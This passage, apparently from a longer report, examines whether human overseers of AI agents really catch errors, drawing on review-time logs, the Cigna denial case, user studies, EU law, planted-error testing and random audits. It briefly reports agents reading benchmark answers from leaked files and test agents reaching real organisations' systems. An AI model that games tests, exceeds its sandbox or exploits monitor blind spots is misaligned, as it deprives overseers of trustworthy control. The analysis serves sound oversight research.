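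The time horizon only weakly supports Anthropic's conclusion that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. An agent with a five-hour horizon fails about half of five-hour tasks, so someone responsible for real payments has good reason to watch it more closely than the horizon might suggest.

Test scores also depend on the tasks in the test. Princeton researchers found that the same agent can score quite differently on customer service tasks and on open-ended problems, and neither involves this company's suppliers. The manager could build her own test from last year's invoices if someone has checked which payments were correct. She would need to keep the old payment records away from the agent so that it couldn't look up the answers. The Princeton researchers found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file that came with each task and from copies posted online, and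 they had to block both before they could trust the scores.

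## Do reviewers' time and attention show that work was checked?

The manager can also look at the overseer's behaviour, because many work systems record when someone opened an item, which attachments they viewed, how long they took and what they changed. Such a log can prove that nobody reviewed a payment. If the overseer approved 40 payments in 20 seconds without opening any invoices, he can't have compared the account numbers. But if he spent five minutes on each payment, the log can't show whether he was checking every digit or answering email with the payment open on another screen.

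### 1.2 seconds per claim

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records reported by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in March 2023. A system called PXDX compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of conditions for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment. Claims that didn't match went to company doctors, who signed off on the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

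Cigna's doctors who used PXDX were in the same position as an overseer who approves an AI agent's requests, because software proposed a decision and a person had to agree to it. PXDX is not an AI agent, though, and Cigna describes it as simple sorting technology that involves no artificial intelligence.

An average can hide careful work. Doctors who spent 0.2 seconds on each of 99 claims and 100 seconds on the hundredth would also average about 1.2 seconds. Still, the average limits how many claims anyone could have reviewed properly. If a review takes at least m seconds and the average time per claim is t̄, then

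$$\text{share of claims reviewed} \le \frac{\bar{t}}{m}$$

By Markov's inequality, if opening a patient's file and reading the relevant part takes at least a minute, the doctors could have done so for at most 2% of the claims.

Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds, but other data give a rougher upper limit on the time spent per claim. According to a company scorecard that ProPublica saw, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays, so a doctor who spent eight hours each weekday doing nothing else would have had just under ten seconds per claim.

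Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna's lawyers say the doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could approve the denial if they agreed with it.

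The minimum time for a review depends on what the reviewer is supposed to read. A doctor who knows the policy by heart might compare two codes in three seconds. An average of 1.2 seconds would then allow review of up to 40% of the claims instead of 2%. Most claims would still have gone unreviewed, but anyone drawing that conclusion would have to justify the three-second estimate.

The speed of the reviews also can't show how many denials were wrong. ProPublica reported that the policy let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. Cigna says it uses the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that 94% of the claims are paid automatically. If the list of conditions was good, the doctors had few errors to catch. But if the 1.2-second figure is accurate, they can't have caught many of the errors there were.

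### The lawsuit against Cigna

Cigna members sued the company in a federal court in California in 2023, claiming that its doctors rubber-stamped the denials. In March 2025 the court dismissed what Cigna calls their primary claim, under the federal law on employee benefits. It let some of the plaintiffs proceed with two other claims, one that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and one of unfair competition under California law. The plaintiffs argue that California requires licensed physicians, not computers, to decide whether care is medically necessary.

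The plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses are also testifying for a similar case in Connecticut. Cigna's lawyers say the evidence will show that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, so the parties may have to establish how long the doctors took.

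### People who checked and still missed the defect

A slow review is harder to judge than a fast one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people decided for themselves when each piece of code was ready to hand over. They resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects, which were errors that the built-in checks did not reveal, even though the instructions had warned them that passing those checks did not guarantee correct code.

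The study distinguishes three levels of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check it, such as inspecting code, running tests or asking the agent questions. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. The manager's logs can record only behavioural oversight, though she could ask the overseer about perceived oversight.

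A reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the code is correct. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to resolve a silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first of two rounds, average confidence was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones. Participants then saw their results, and many learned they had handed over faulty code, but their confidence was no better calibrated in the second round.

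Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing checks by the same person. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a full point higher, on average, for the one they caught. Ratings from different people were not comparable, because those who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not necessarily spend more time or run more tests.

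Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far the checking got in each of the 71 cases:

| How far the checking got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checks for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| A result that exposed the defect, but the participant didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
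| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did some checking beyond what was compulsory in 65 of the 71 cases (92%), so a dashboard that recorded whether they had checked the code would show excellent results. They fixed the defect in 43% of those 65 cases and in none of the six without extra checking. In this small sample, a lack of extra checking was a bad sign, but extra checking didn't mean the defect was likely to be fixed.

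For example, in one task the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example, or even running a sensible test with a cancelled charge, would not necessarily expose the error. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, since the balance should then be zero. A log might record all three tests as "ran code", so someone would have to know about the defect, or at least think about refunds, to tell which test was useful.

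The frequency of extra checking also did not reflect participants' improvement. Between the two rounds, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, while the share of cases with extra checking stayed at about 92%. Participants mainly got better at recognising what their checks revealed. To classify the checks, the researchers had to read participants' messages and test code by hand. Two of them agreed on 75% of the sample they both coded, so even careful people with the full record sometimes disagreed about what a reviewer was doing.

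### Time, typing and eye movements

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the difference is probably an effect of finding the defect, because someone who finds one then has to repair the code and test it again. The difference is therefore weak grounds for telling reviewers to take five minutes longer.

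Participants spent about 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they resolved a silent defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. Multiplying these shares by the average task times gives roughly 6.7 minutes without typing when they resolved the defect and 2.5 minutes when they missed it. They typed for about four minutes and three minutes respectively, so most of the extra time was spent not typing. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases during that time. They may also have been waiting for the agent to finish a repair, which is another reason not to treat a pause as proof of thought.

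Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze. Across all participants, people's eyes came to rest on about 147 points per minute when they resolved a defect and about 167 when they did not. But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other looked at more points per minute on the one they caught. A company that used the first result to flag inattentive reviewers could flag people on the tasks they were doing well.

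Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not reliably differ between resolved and missed defects, or between correct and faulty code. Physical arousal fell gradually over the session, probably because people settled in. The glasses also measured pulse, but the signal was too noisy to use.

Programming skill mattered more than these signals. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, so the percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results. So a log that identifies the reviewer may be useful if the company also knows how well that person understands the work.

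The experiment used short Python tasks and defects that the researchers had chosen. The defects varied greatly in how easy they were to find, so the overall rate of 28 in 71 depends on which ones were chosen. Two-thirds of the tasks contained some kind of defect, far more than one would expect from a decent agent. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so reviewers might do worse in ordinary work. But one participant described the tasks as low-stakes and said they would check serious work more carefully.

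### Faster reviews with similar accuracy

A better display can shorten a review without making it worse, which is another problem with using review time as evidence of checking. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies led by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington, with 12 participants each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows people its plan, its actions and screenshots.

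In the first study, participants worked with the agent on several tasks at once. They got a wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant wanted a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but the browser showed only two. A record of which evidence the participant opened would have made the review look careful, even though the log was wrong.

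The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants liked a flowchart of the process least and found the fewest errors with it. The third study tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent's answer than with the old display.

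The third study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy. It does show why review times from before and after a redesign are hard to compare. A manager who saw review times fall might suspect that people had stopped paying attention, when the new display had only made the same errors quicker to find. She also couldn't conclude from faster work and higher confidence that people were catching more errors.

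### Comments, reasons and corrections

A comment seems like better evidence of checking than a long pause, but that depends on what the comment says. Before the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. One said that a long exchange with an agent could still be mindless if it consisted mainly of replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Counting messages would make someone who replied this way look heavily involved.

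Written reasons are also weak evidence of review if software can supply them. Cigna's lawyers say that its denial letters gave specific reasons, including the relevant coverage policy. Software that finds a mismatch between two codes can print that mismatch as the reason, whether or not the doctor who signs the letter has looked at the claim. A reason is better evidence of review if the reviewer had to find it in the material, for example that the last two digits of an account number were swapped.

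Even a specific reason from someone who looked at the records can be wrong. ProPublica told the story of Nick van Terheyden, a doctor who appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records did not show a previously documented deficiency. The test had found a deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without it. About seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided it had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

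In the Microsoft studies, people who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A company that asks reviewers for reasons should therefore ask what they compared and what they found, because a reviewer can make a general remark about the process and still have missed an error.

A justified correction is the strongest evidence in an ordinary log that work was checked, because it shows that someone looked at that item, recognised the error and acted. But a good agent makes few errors, so a careful reviewer may go a month without correcting any. A company could plant errors for reviewers to find.

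### When review time becomes a target

Review time is most informative when the reviewer has no reason to manipulate it. Suppose that 90% of the overseer's careful reviews last longer than 30 seconds, but only 20% of his careless ones do, and that he is equally likely to be careful or careless. If a review lasts longer than 30 seconds, the chance that it was careful is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.2}\approx 82\%$$

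Now suppose the company's software disables the approval button for the first 30 seconds of every review. Careful and careless reviews now both last at least that long, so a review's length no longer helps and the chance goes back to 50%. The company would also pay for at least 25 hours of review per 3,000 payments, and the overseer might spend some of that time looking at his phone.

Longer reviews may not help even an honest overseer. In the research on rare targets, slowing people down was one of the remedies that failed. A uniform minimum review time also requires as much time for a familiar monthly bill as for a new supplier with foreign bank details, although the second deserves much more.

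A target for speed is likely to do more harm. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. ProPublica's report doesn't establish that the scorecards made anyone work faster, or that Cigna penalised slow doctors. But doctors who received them had an obvious reason to think their employer valued speed.

Other measures are just as easy to satisfy. If the manager counts opened attachments, the overseer can open them without reading them. If she rewards pauses in typing, he can leave his desk. She could still use these logs to find impossible reviews, such as a thousand payments approved in a minute, as long as she doesn't assume the remaining reviews were good. She could also investigate review times that cluster just above a required minimum. If most reviews last 31 seconds under a 30-second rule, the overseer is probably waiting for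 the time to pass.

### What European law requires

Two European laws bear on whether a person's approval is enough. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This legal category includes many systems for hiring and credit scoring. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

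These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or review time, and it does not expressly require anyone to test whether overseers notice errors. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective unless someone has tested it, and complying with the Act's rules on risk management and record-keeping might produce some of the evidence. The article is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, so one careless approval is not enough,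 although two careless reviewers could still approve a wrong match.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. European data-protection authorities say in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that a company cannot avoid this restriction just by having an employee click "approve". They say human involvement has to be meaningful, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

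The guidelines also tell organisations to record, in their data-protection impact assessment, how far people are involved in a decision and at what stage. This requirement comes closer to asking for evidence, but the record describes the review process rather than measuring how many errors it catches. Under these guidelines, an employee who approved a loan refusal in 1.2 seconds could hardly claim to have considered all the relevant data, but one who read the whole file and still missed an error could make that claim.

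## Can planted errors show whether reviewers would notice real ones?

A reviewer who reads a whole file and misses an error can leave the same log as one who reads a file with no errors. The manager can tell them apart if she already knows where the errors are. Her company could insert known errors at random into the agent's ordinary work, without telling the overseer which items contain them, and count how many he stops. For the invoice agent, a planted error might be a payment with two digits of the account number swapped.

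Suppose a company tries this on the two agents that each had 16 interventions in 1,000 hours. Agent A's overseer stops 40 of 50 planted errors and Agent B's stops 2 of 50. If the overseers catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{r-b}{\hat c}, \qquad \hat c = \frac{s}{S}$$

where r is the intervention rate, b the rate of interventions that have nothing to do with errors, S the number of planted errors and s the number caught. With b at zero, this gives 0.016/0.80 = 0.02 errors per hour for Agent A and 0.016/0.04 = 0.40 for Agent B.

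The count of interventions has to exclude catches of planted errors. If the manager added the 40 planted errors caught in Agent A's work to its 16 ordinary interventions, her estimate would be 3.5 times as high as it should be.

Both parts of the fraction are uncertain. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error is roughly

$$\text{SE}(\ln\hat\lambda)\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}+\frac{1-\hat c}{s}}$$

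where K is the number of error-driven interventions.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| 95% interval for the catch rate | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Estimated errors per hour | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Range from uncertainty in the catch rate alone | 0.018 to 0.024 | 0.12 to 1.5 |
| Range with uncertainty in the 16 interventions added | 0.012 to 0.033 | 0.09 to 1.7 |

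The approximation is crude for Agent B, whose overseer caught only two planted errors, but the two agents' ranges are far apart. Most of the uncertainty about Agent A comes from having only 16 interventions, so planting more errors would hardly reduce it. Planting more would help a lot for Agent B, although a manager who learns that her overseer misses about 95% of errors may not need a more precise estimate.

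The measured catch rate depends on where the company plants the errors. Suppose an overseer opens only one payment in twenty and catches 80% of the errors in those he opens, so he catches 4% of all errors. Errors planted at random among all payments will show the 4% rate. If the company plants them only in payments he opens, the measured rate will be 80%, and the manager will underestimate the error rate by a factor of 20.

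The manager's log has no interventions, so the formula gives an error rate of zero for any catch rate above zero. Planted errors would still give her the catch rate she needs to put an upper limit on the error rate. If her overseer had reviewed all 3,000 payments and caught 40 of 50 planted errors, she could take the low end of the interval for his catch rate, 0.67, and put the limit at about 3/(3,000 × 0.67), or 0.15%. In fact he switched on auto-approve after two days. Planting errors in 1% of payments would have meant about three a day. An overseer with an 80% catch rate would miss all three less than 1% of the time, so she could have discovered the problem by the end of the third day.

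### From software faults to false guns

The calculation comes from software testing. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting faults in programs in the early 1970s, and programmers call the method error seeding or fault seeding. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, describes it as adding faults to a program without informing the testers, then using the share they find to judge how effective the testing has been. If testers find s of S planted faults and n real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

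$$\hat N = n\,\frac{S}{s}$$

Suppose a developer plants 100 faults and the testers find 80 of them, along with 60 real ones. The program probably had about 75 real faults, of which 15 remain. Cameron notes that this estimate depends on the planted faults being representative of the real ones.

Airports adopted the same idea for baggage screening. Orrd (2000), in *Is that a gun or just a security test?*, reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was about to show screeners false images of weapons on their X-ray screens. An FAA adviser told him that the idea was about ten years old, but that PCs had only recently become powerful enough. In an early FAA test plan, Maguire and Dunn asked whether the images would improve and maintain screeners' detection as well as measure it. Those aims partly conflict, because a test that makes people more alert also changes what it measures.

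The system, threat image projection, now adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was false. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the false image removed. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one airport caught 88% of the false threats, and cite earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%.

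Scores on planted errors rise with real detection, but they are probably too high. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million false threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. In about 1,200 covert tests at the airport's X-ray machines, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners, the screeners caught 79% of the items, a lower rate than for the false images. The odds of catching a real item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's image score. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found such a link in one dataset but not in another.

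False images are therefore better for telling good screeners from poor ones than for measuring the true catch rate. This is a problem for the manager, who has to divide by that rate.

She also needs many planted errors before she can judge individuals. A score's reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for someone, and that took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year. At three planted errors a day, the invoice company would need about two to four months to plant that many. The airport's figures may not carry over to invoices, but 50 planted errors are probably too few to justify disciplining anyone.

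### What covert tests found in the United States

American screeners have done much worse in covert tests. In 2015, officials briefed on an inspector general's findings told ABC News that Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. This 4% success rate isn't directly comparable to the 80% or 90% on false images, because the covert tests included pat-downs, which images on an X-ray screen can't test. In one test, an undercover agent set off a metal detector, and the screeners who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the inspector general blamed technology and procedures as well as human error.

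Comparing covert tests with other covert tests is fairer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its 2016 report *Aviation Security* says that TSA found, from tests by an independent contractor, that the pass rates in one of its own covert testing programmes were likely higher than screeners' actual performance. However, Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reported that the inspector general told Congress the agency's own covert tests had shown failures similar to those his auditors found.

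TSA then redesigned its tests, but the problem persisted. For GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), auditors calculated detection rates for more than 15,000 covert tests and compared the results that airport staff and headquarters staff got from the same tests. They concluded that TSA still couldn't ensure the quality of the tests its airport staff ran. The detection rates are classified, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was. It may have arisen because, for example, screeners recognised a local tester or a colleague warned them. Defense Daily describes an earlier case in which an internal TSA message gave away details of the inspector general's testers, including that they travelled as a couple.

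Later results are hard to use as a measure of progress. In *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) cite a source who said screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that an inspector general's audit completed in November 2025 again raised serious concerns, but that audit is classified too.

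The invoice company should take seriously the dispute over who ran the tests. A team leader who plants errors for his own staff has some reason to choose easy ones. Someone outside the team could plant the errors instead, but would need access to the payment system and enough knowledge of the work to invent a plausible error.

### Planted errors that are too easy

The choice of planted errors can determine the catch rate. At the European airport, the quality control team rated the difficulty of each covert test. In Buser and colleagues' statistical model, a screener with an average image score, working at the baseline checkpoint and machine, finds a gun in about 82% of the easiest tests, 61% of the middle group and 35% of the hardest. The team reviewed its difficulty ratings after seeing the results, so hindsight may have widened the gap. Even so, a tester could get almost any catch rate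 between 35% and 82% by choosing which tests to run.

Some planted errors are easy to spot because they look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 false threat images. In 34% of them, the screeners judged that the threat looked artificially placed or the situation was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. This was true of 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. The researchers warn that screeners might learn to look for these oddities instead of weapons. The FAA was concerned about realism from the beginning, and in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) planned to compare screeners' performance on real and false threat images.

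Planting the wrong mix of errors distorts the estimate as much as planting unrealistic ones. Suppose again that Agent B's overseer catches all 16 bounced payments but none of the 384 payments to wrong accounts. If the company plants 25 of each, he will catch half of the planted errors, and the estimated error rate will be 0.032 per hour instead of 0.40. The manager could avoid this by planting errors in the same proportions as the real ones, but she doesn't know those proportions.

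She can calculate a separate rate for each kind instead. For bounced payments, the overseer catches all 25 planted errors, so his 16 interventions probably account for all the real ones. For wrong accounts, he catches none of the planted errors and has no interventions, so she can't tell from his log how often these errors happen and needs to look for them by other means. Calculating separate rates requires many more planted errors. Fifty for each of six kinds makes 300, which would take about three months at three or four a day.

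The best source of realistic errors is probably the agent's history. An accountant could collect errors that the company discovered late and plant copies with the names and amounts changed. This takes staff time, and the collection will lack any errors that nobody found, which may be the hardest to notice.

### Familiar tests and extra vigilance

Reviewers may also recognise a planted error because they have seen it before. The European airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with every item shown from four angles. A screener who saw the average number of false threats for four years would have seen each item four or five times. The average hit rate rose over those years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned the images.

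The usual remedy is to replace the errors. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, and Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more, starting with the easiest, when the average hit rate approaches 90%. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger also recommend a large library that represents the items screeners need to find. The invoice company would likewise need a steady supply of new errors, known to as few people as possible. The new errors would have to be about as hard to catch as the old ones, or the company couldn't compare catch rates from month to month.

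Planting errors can also make people more alert, because people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. Airports want this effect, and TSA told GAO that false images were effective at keeping screeners vigilant. But it misleads a company that plants errors for a month, stops, and keeps using the catch rate it measured. Suppose the overseer catches 90% of errors during the trial and 60% afterwards. If the manager keeps dividing the number of errors caught by 0.9, her estimate of the agent's error rate will be a third too low.

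She could keep planting errors for as long as she relies on the catch rate. The overseer's extra vigilance then does some good, and the measurement applies to the way he actually works. At a dollar per review, planting errors in 1% of payments costs about 30 dollars of his time per 3,000 payments, plus the cost of inventing them. She could also plant errors so rarely that they hardly affect him, but at one in every 1,000 payments, planting 50 would take five months, and the company may be using a different model by then.

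Immediate feedback can also lead reviewers to dismiss real errors. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only encounter threats as false images may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no false image. An overseer who flags a suspicious payment and learns that nobody planted it could likewise assume it is legitimate. Covert tests help at airports because they keep people expecting real threats. The invoice company could require a full check of every flagged payment before revealing whether it was planted.

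A high catch rate also means little if the overseer refuses almost everything. Someone who rejected all 3,050 payments would catch all 50 planted errors, so the manager also needs to count how often he rejects correct payments. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false alarm rate because the airport's system recorded only total rejections, and many of those were for things like oversized bottles of liquid.

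### Keeping a planted error harmless

A planted payment could send real money to a stranger if the overseer approves it, whereas a false gun on a screen can't hurt anyone if the screener misses it. The company therefore has to stop the payment from leaving its bank account even after approval. It could keep a hidden list of planted payments and have separate software cancel each one just before execution. This takes engineering time and creates a new risk, since a fault in the list could cancel a real payment or release a planted one. Testing the overseer in a realistic copy of the payment system would be safer, but he might notice the copy and check more carefully.

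*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reviews incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in which security tests went wrong and the AI agents being tested got into real organisations' systems. In one of the Anthropic cases, a fictional target had the same name as a real organisation, and the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. An invented supplier could just as easily share its name with a real one. Raftari recommends checking invented names against real systems beforehand and testing in an environment with no route to uncontrolled public systems.

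Planted errors in an agent's work can also spread, which isn't a problem with baggage. If someone plants an error in the third step of a long task, the agent may use it in the fourth and fifth, so removing it at the end doesn't repair the work. Planting the error in a finished item avoids this, but tests only the final review, not whether the overseer can spot trouble while the agent is working.

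### Proposals for overseers of AI agents

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes regularly planting errors to check the people who oversee AI systems that write, defend and test software. Ghanem treats the share of planted errors a reviewer catches unaided as a sign of competence, and the catch rate over time as a sign of vigilance. Together, the two measures could help a manager choose a remedy. A reviewer who still does well in the unaided test but catches fewer planted errors in daily work has probably stopped looking carefully. If both rates fall, the reviewer may have lost the skill.

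Ghanem also compares a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. That is too strict for a short record. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer has about a 90% chance of seeing no errors in 100 payments. After 3,000 payments the chance is about 5%, and a lack of overrides becomes suspicious. Matching rates don't prove much either, because a reviewer could reject ten good payments and approve ten bad ones. The comparison also requires someone to measure the machine's error rate independently of the reviewer.

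The most useful of Ghanem's measures tests whether planted errors are a fair substitute for real ones. It is the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\text{share missed among the AI system's own errors}}{\text{share missed among independently planted errors}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that reviewers miss planted errors and the agent's own errors equally often. If they miss 20% of planted errors and 60% of the agent's own, the ratio is 3. The manager who divides the number of errors caught by 80%, when the true catch rate is 40%, will then estimate half as many errors as there are. To calculate the ratio, she needs a set of the agent's real errors that someone else has already found. She would also have to recalculate it whenever the model changes. Ghanem adds that companies should keep their planted errors secret and change them regularly.

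Raftari proposes a similar test for people who approve an agent's actions. Evaluators would mix in requests that are prohibited or of doubtful scope and measure how often reviewers correctly reject them, how long reviewers take and how much effort they need. The results could settle the question left open by Claude Code's 93% approval rate. If users refused only 20 of 100 planted bad requests, and all their refusals of real ones were justified, about 350 of every 1,000 real requests were probably bad. If they refused nearly all the planted ones, the number would be close to 70. Requests of doubtful scope are harder to score because the evaluators have to agree on the right answer before anyone sees the reviewers' decisions.

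Ghanem and Raftari both describe their frameworks as untested, and neither reports results from a company that has planted errors to test its overseers. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is a similar test on a small scale, because the researchers chose the silent defects and so knew which ones participants had missed. But it lasted a single session, and an overseer's catch rate could be quite different after six months with the same agent.

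## What does rechecking a random sample reveal?

Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the agent's own, and someone has to invent them. A random audit avoids both problems because it uses real work. The company picks a random sample of the agent's finished work, including work that nobody flagged, and someone other than the overseer checks it thoroughly.

Rechecking ten hours of work would probably be enough to tell apart Agents A and B, which each had 16 interventions in 1,000 hours. Agent A's overseer misses 0.004 errors per hour and Agent B's misses 0.384, so ten hours would contain an average of 0.04 missed errors for A and 3.84 for B. If those errors follow a Poisson process and the auditor finds every one, the chance of finding none is e^(−0.04), or 96%, for A and e^(−3.84), or 2%, for B. After a clean audit, a manager who had thought the two agents equally likely could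 put the odds at about 45 to 1 in favour of A. It would be better to spread the ten hours across the record, because Agent B's errors may come in bursts that a single block of time would miss.

A clean audit doesn't show that an agent is as good as Agent A. By the rule of three, ten clean hours rule out only rates above 0.3 missed errors per hour, which is 75 times Agent A's rate. An agent whose overseer missed one error every ten hours on average would have a 37% chance of a clean audit.

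The audit also supplies the number that the intervention log lacks. If m is the rate of missed errors that the auditor finds, r the intervention rate and b the rate of interventions unrelated to errors, then

$$\hat\lambda = (r-b)+\hat m, \qquad \hat c = \frac{r-b}{(r-b)+\hat m}$$

Suppose the auditor checks 100 hours of Agent B's work and finds 38 missed errors. With b at zero, the estimated error rate is 0.016 + 0.38, or about 0.40 per hour, and the estimated catch rate is 4%.

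The catch rate and the error rate in unreviewed work are closely linked. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which is about checking the answers of language models, gives a formula that in the present terms reads

$$u = q\,\frac{1-c}{1-v}$$

where u is the error rate in unreviewed work, q the error rate in all work, and v the share that someone reviews. It assumes that review catches every error in the work it covers. Suppose an overseer reviews 200 of 1,000 payments and finds six errors, and an audit suggests that 0.75% of the other 800, or about six, are also wrong. Then q is 1.2%, v is 20%, and the catch rate is 50%. Once q and v are fixed, either u or c determines the other, so a company that presents a high catch rate and a low rate of remaining errors as two separate findings is counting the same evidence twice.

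### How much work to audit

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed error, an auditor who recognises a share a of them has to check about

$$H \approx \frac{3}{m\,a}$$

hours of work. Auditors miss things too. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a literature review in which software inspections found 57% of the defects in code and design documents on average.

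| Missed errors per 1,000 hours | Hours to audit if the auditor finds every error | Hours to audit if the auditor finds 57% |
|---|---|---|
| 384 (Agent B) | 8 | 14 |
| 40 | 75 | 130 |
| 4 (Agent A) | 750 | 1,300 |

An audit can therefore expose a poorly supervised agent quickly, but showing that an agent is very good takes a long time. An auditor who finds only 57% of errors has an 11% chance of finding none in ten hours of Agent B's work, compared with 2% for an auditor who finds every error.

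The calculation is too optimistic if the auditor and the overseer tend to miss the same errors. An auditor who looks at the same payment screen as the overseer may accept the same wrong account numbers. The auditor should have better evidence, such as the original invoice and bank details that the supplier has confirmed by phone. The company can also plant a few errors in the audit sample to check the auditor.

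At the invoice company, nobody checked the last 2,400 payments. If an accountant carefully checks 300 of them at random and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, so as many as 24 of the 2,400 could still be bad. If she checks all 2,400 and finds none, the upper limit for future payments of the same kind is one in 800. The manager needed to rule out a rate of one in 3,200 to stop reviewing payments with an average loss of 4,000 dollars. Even a perfect audit of this record can't justify auto-approving the larger payments, though it could show that the smaller ones are already going wrong.

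### Checking risky work more often

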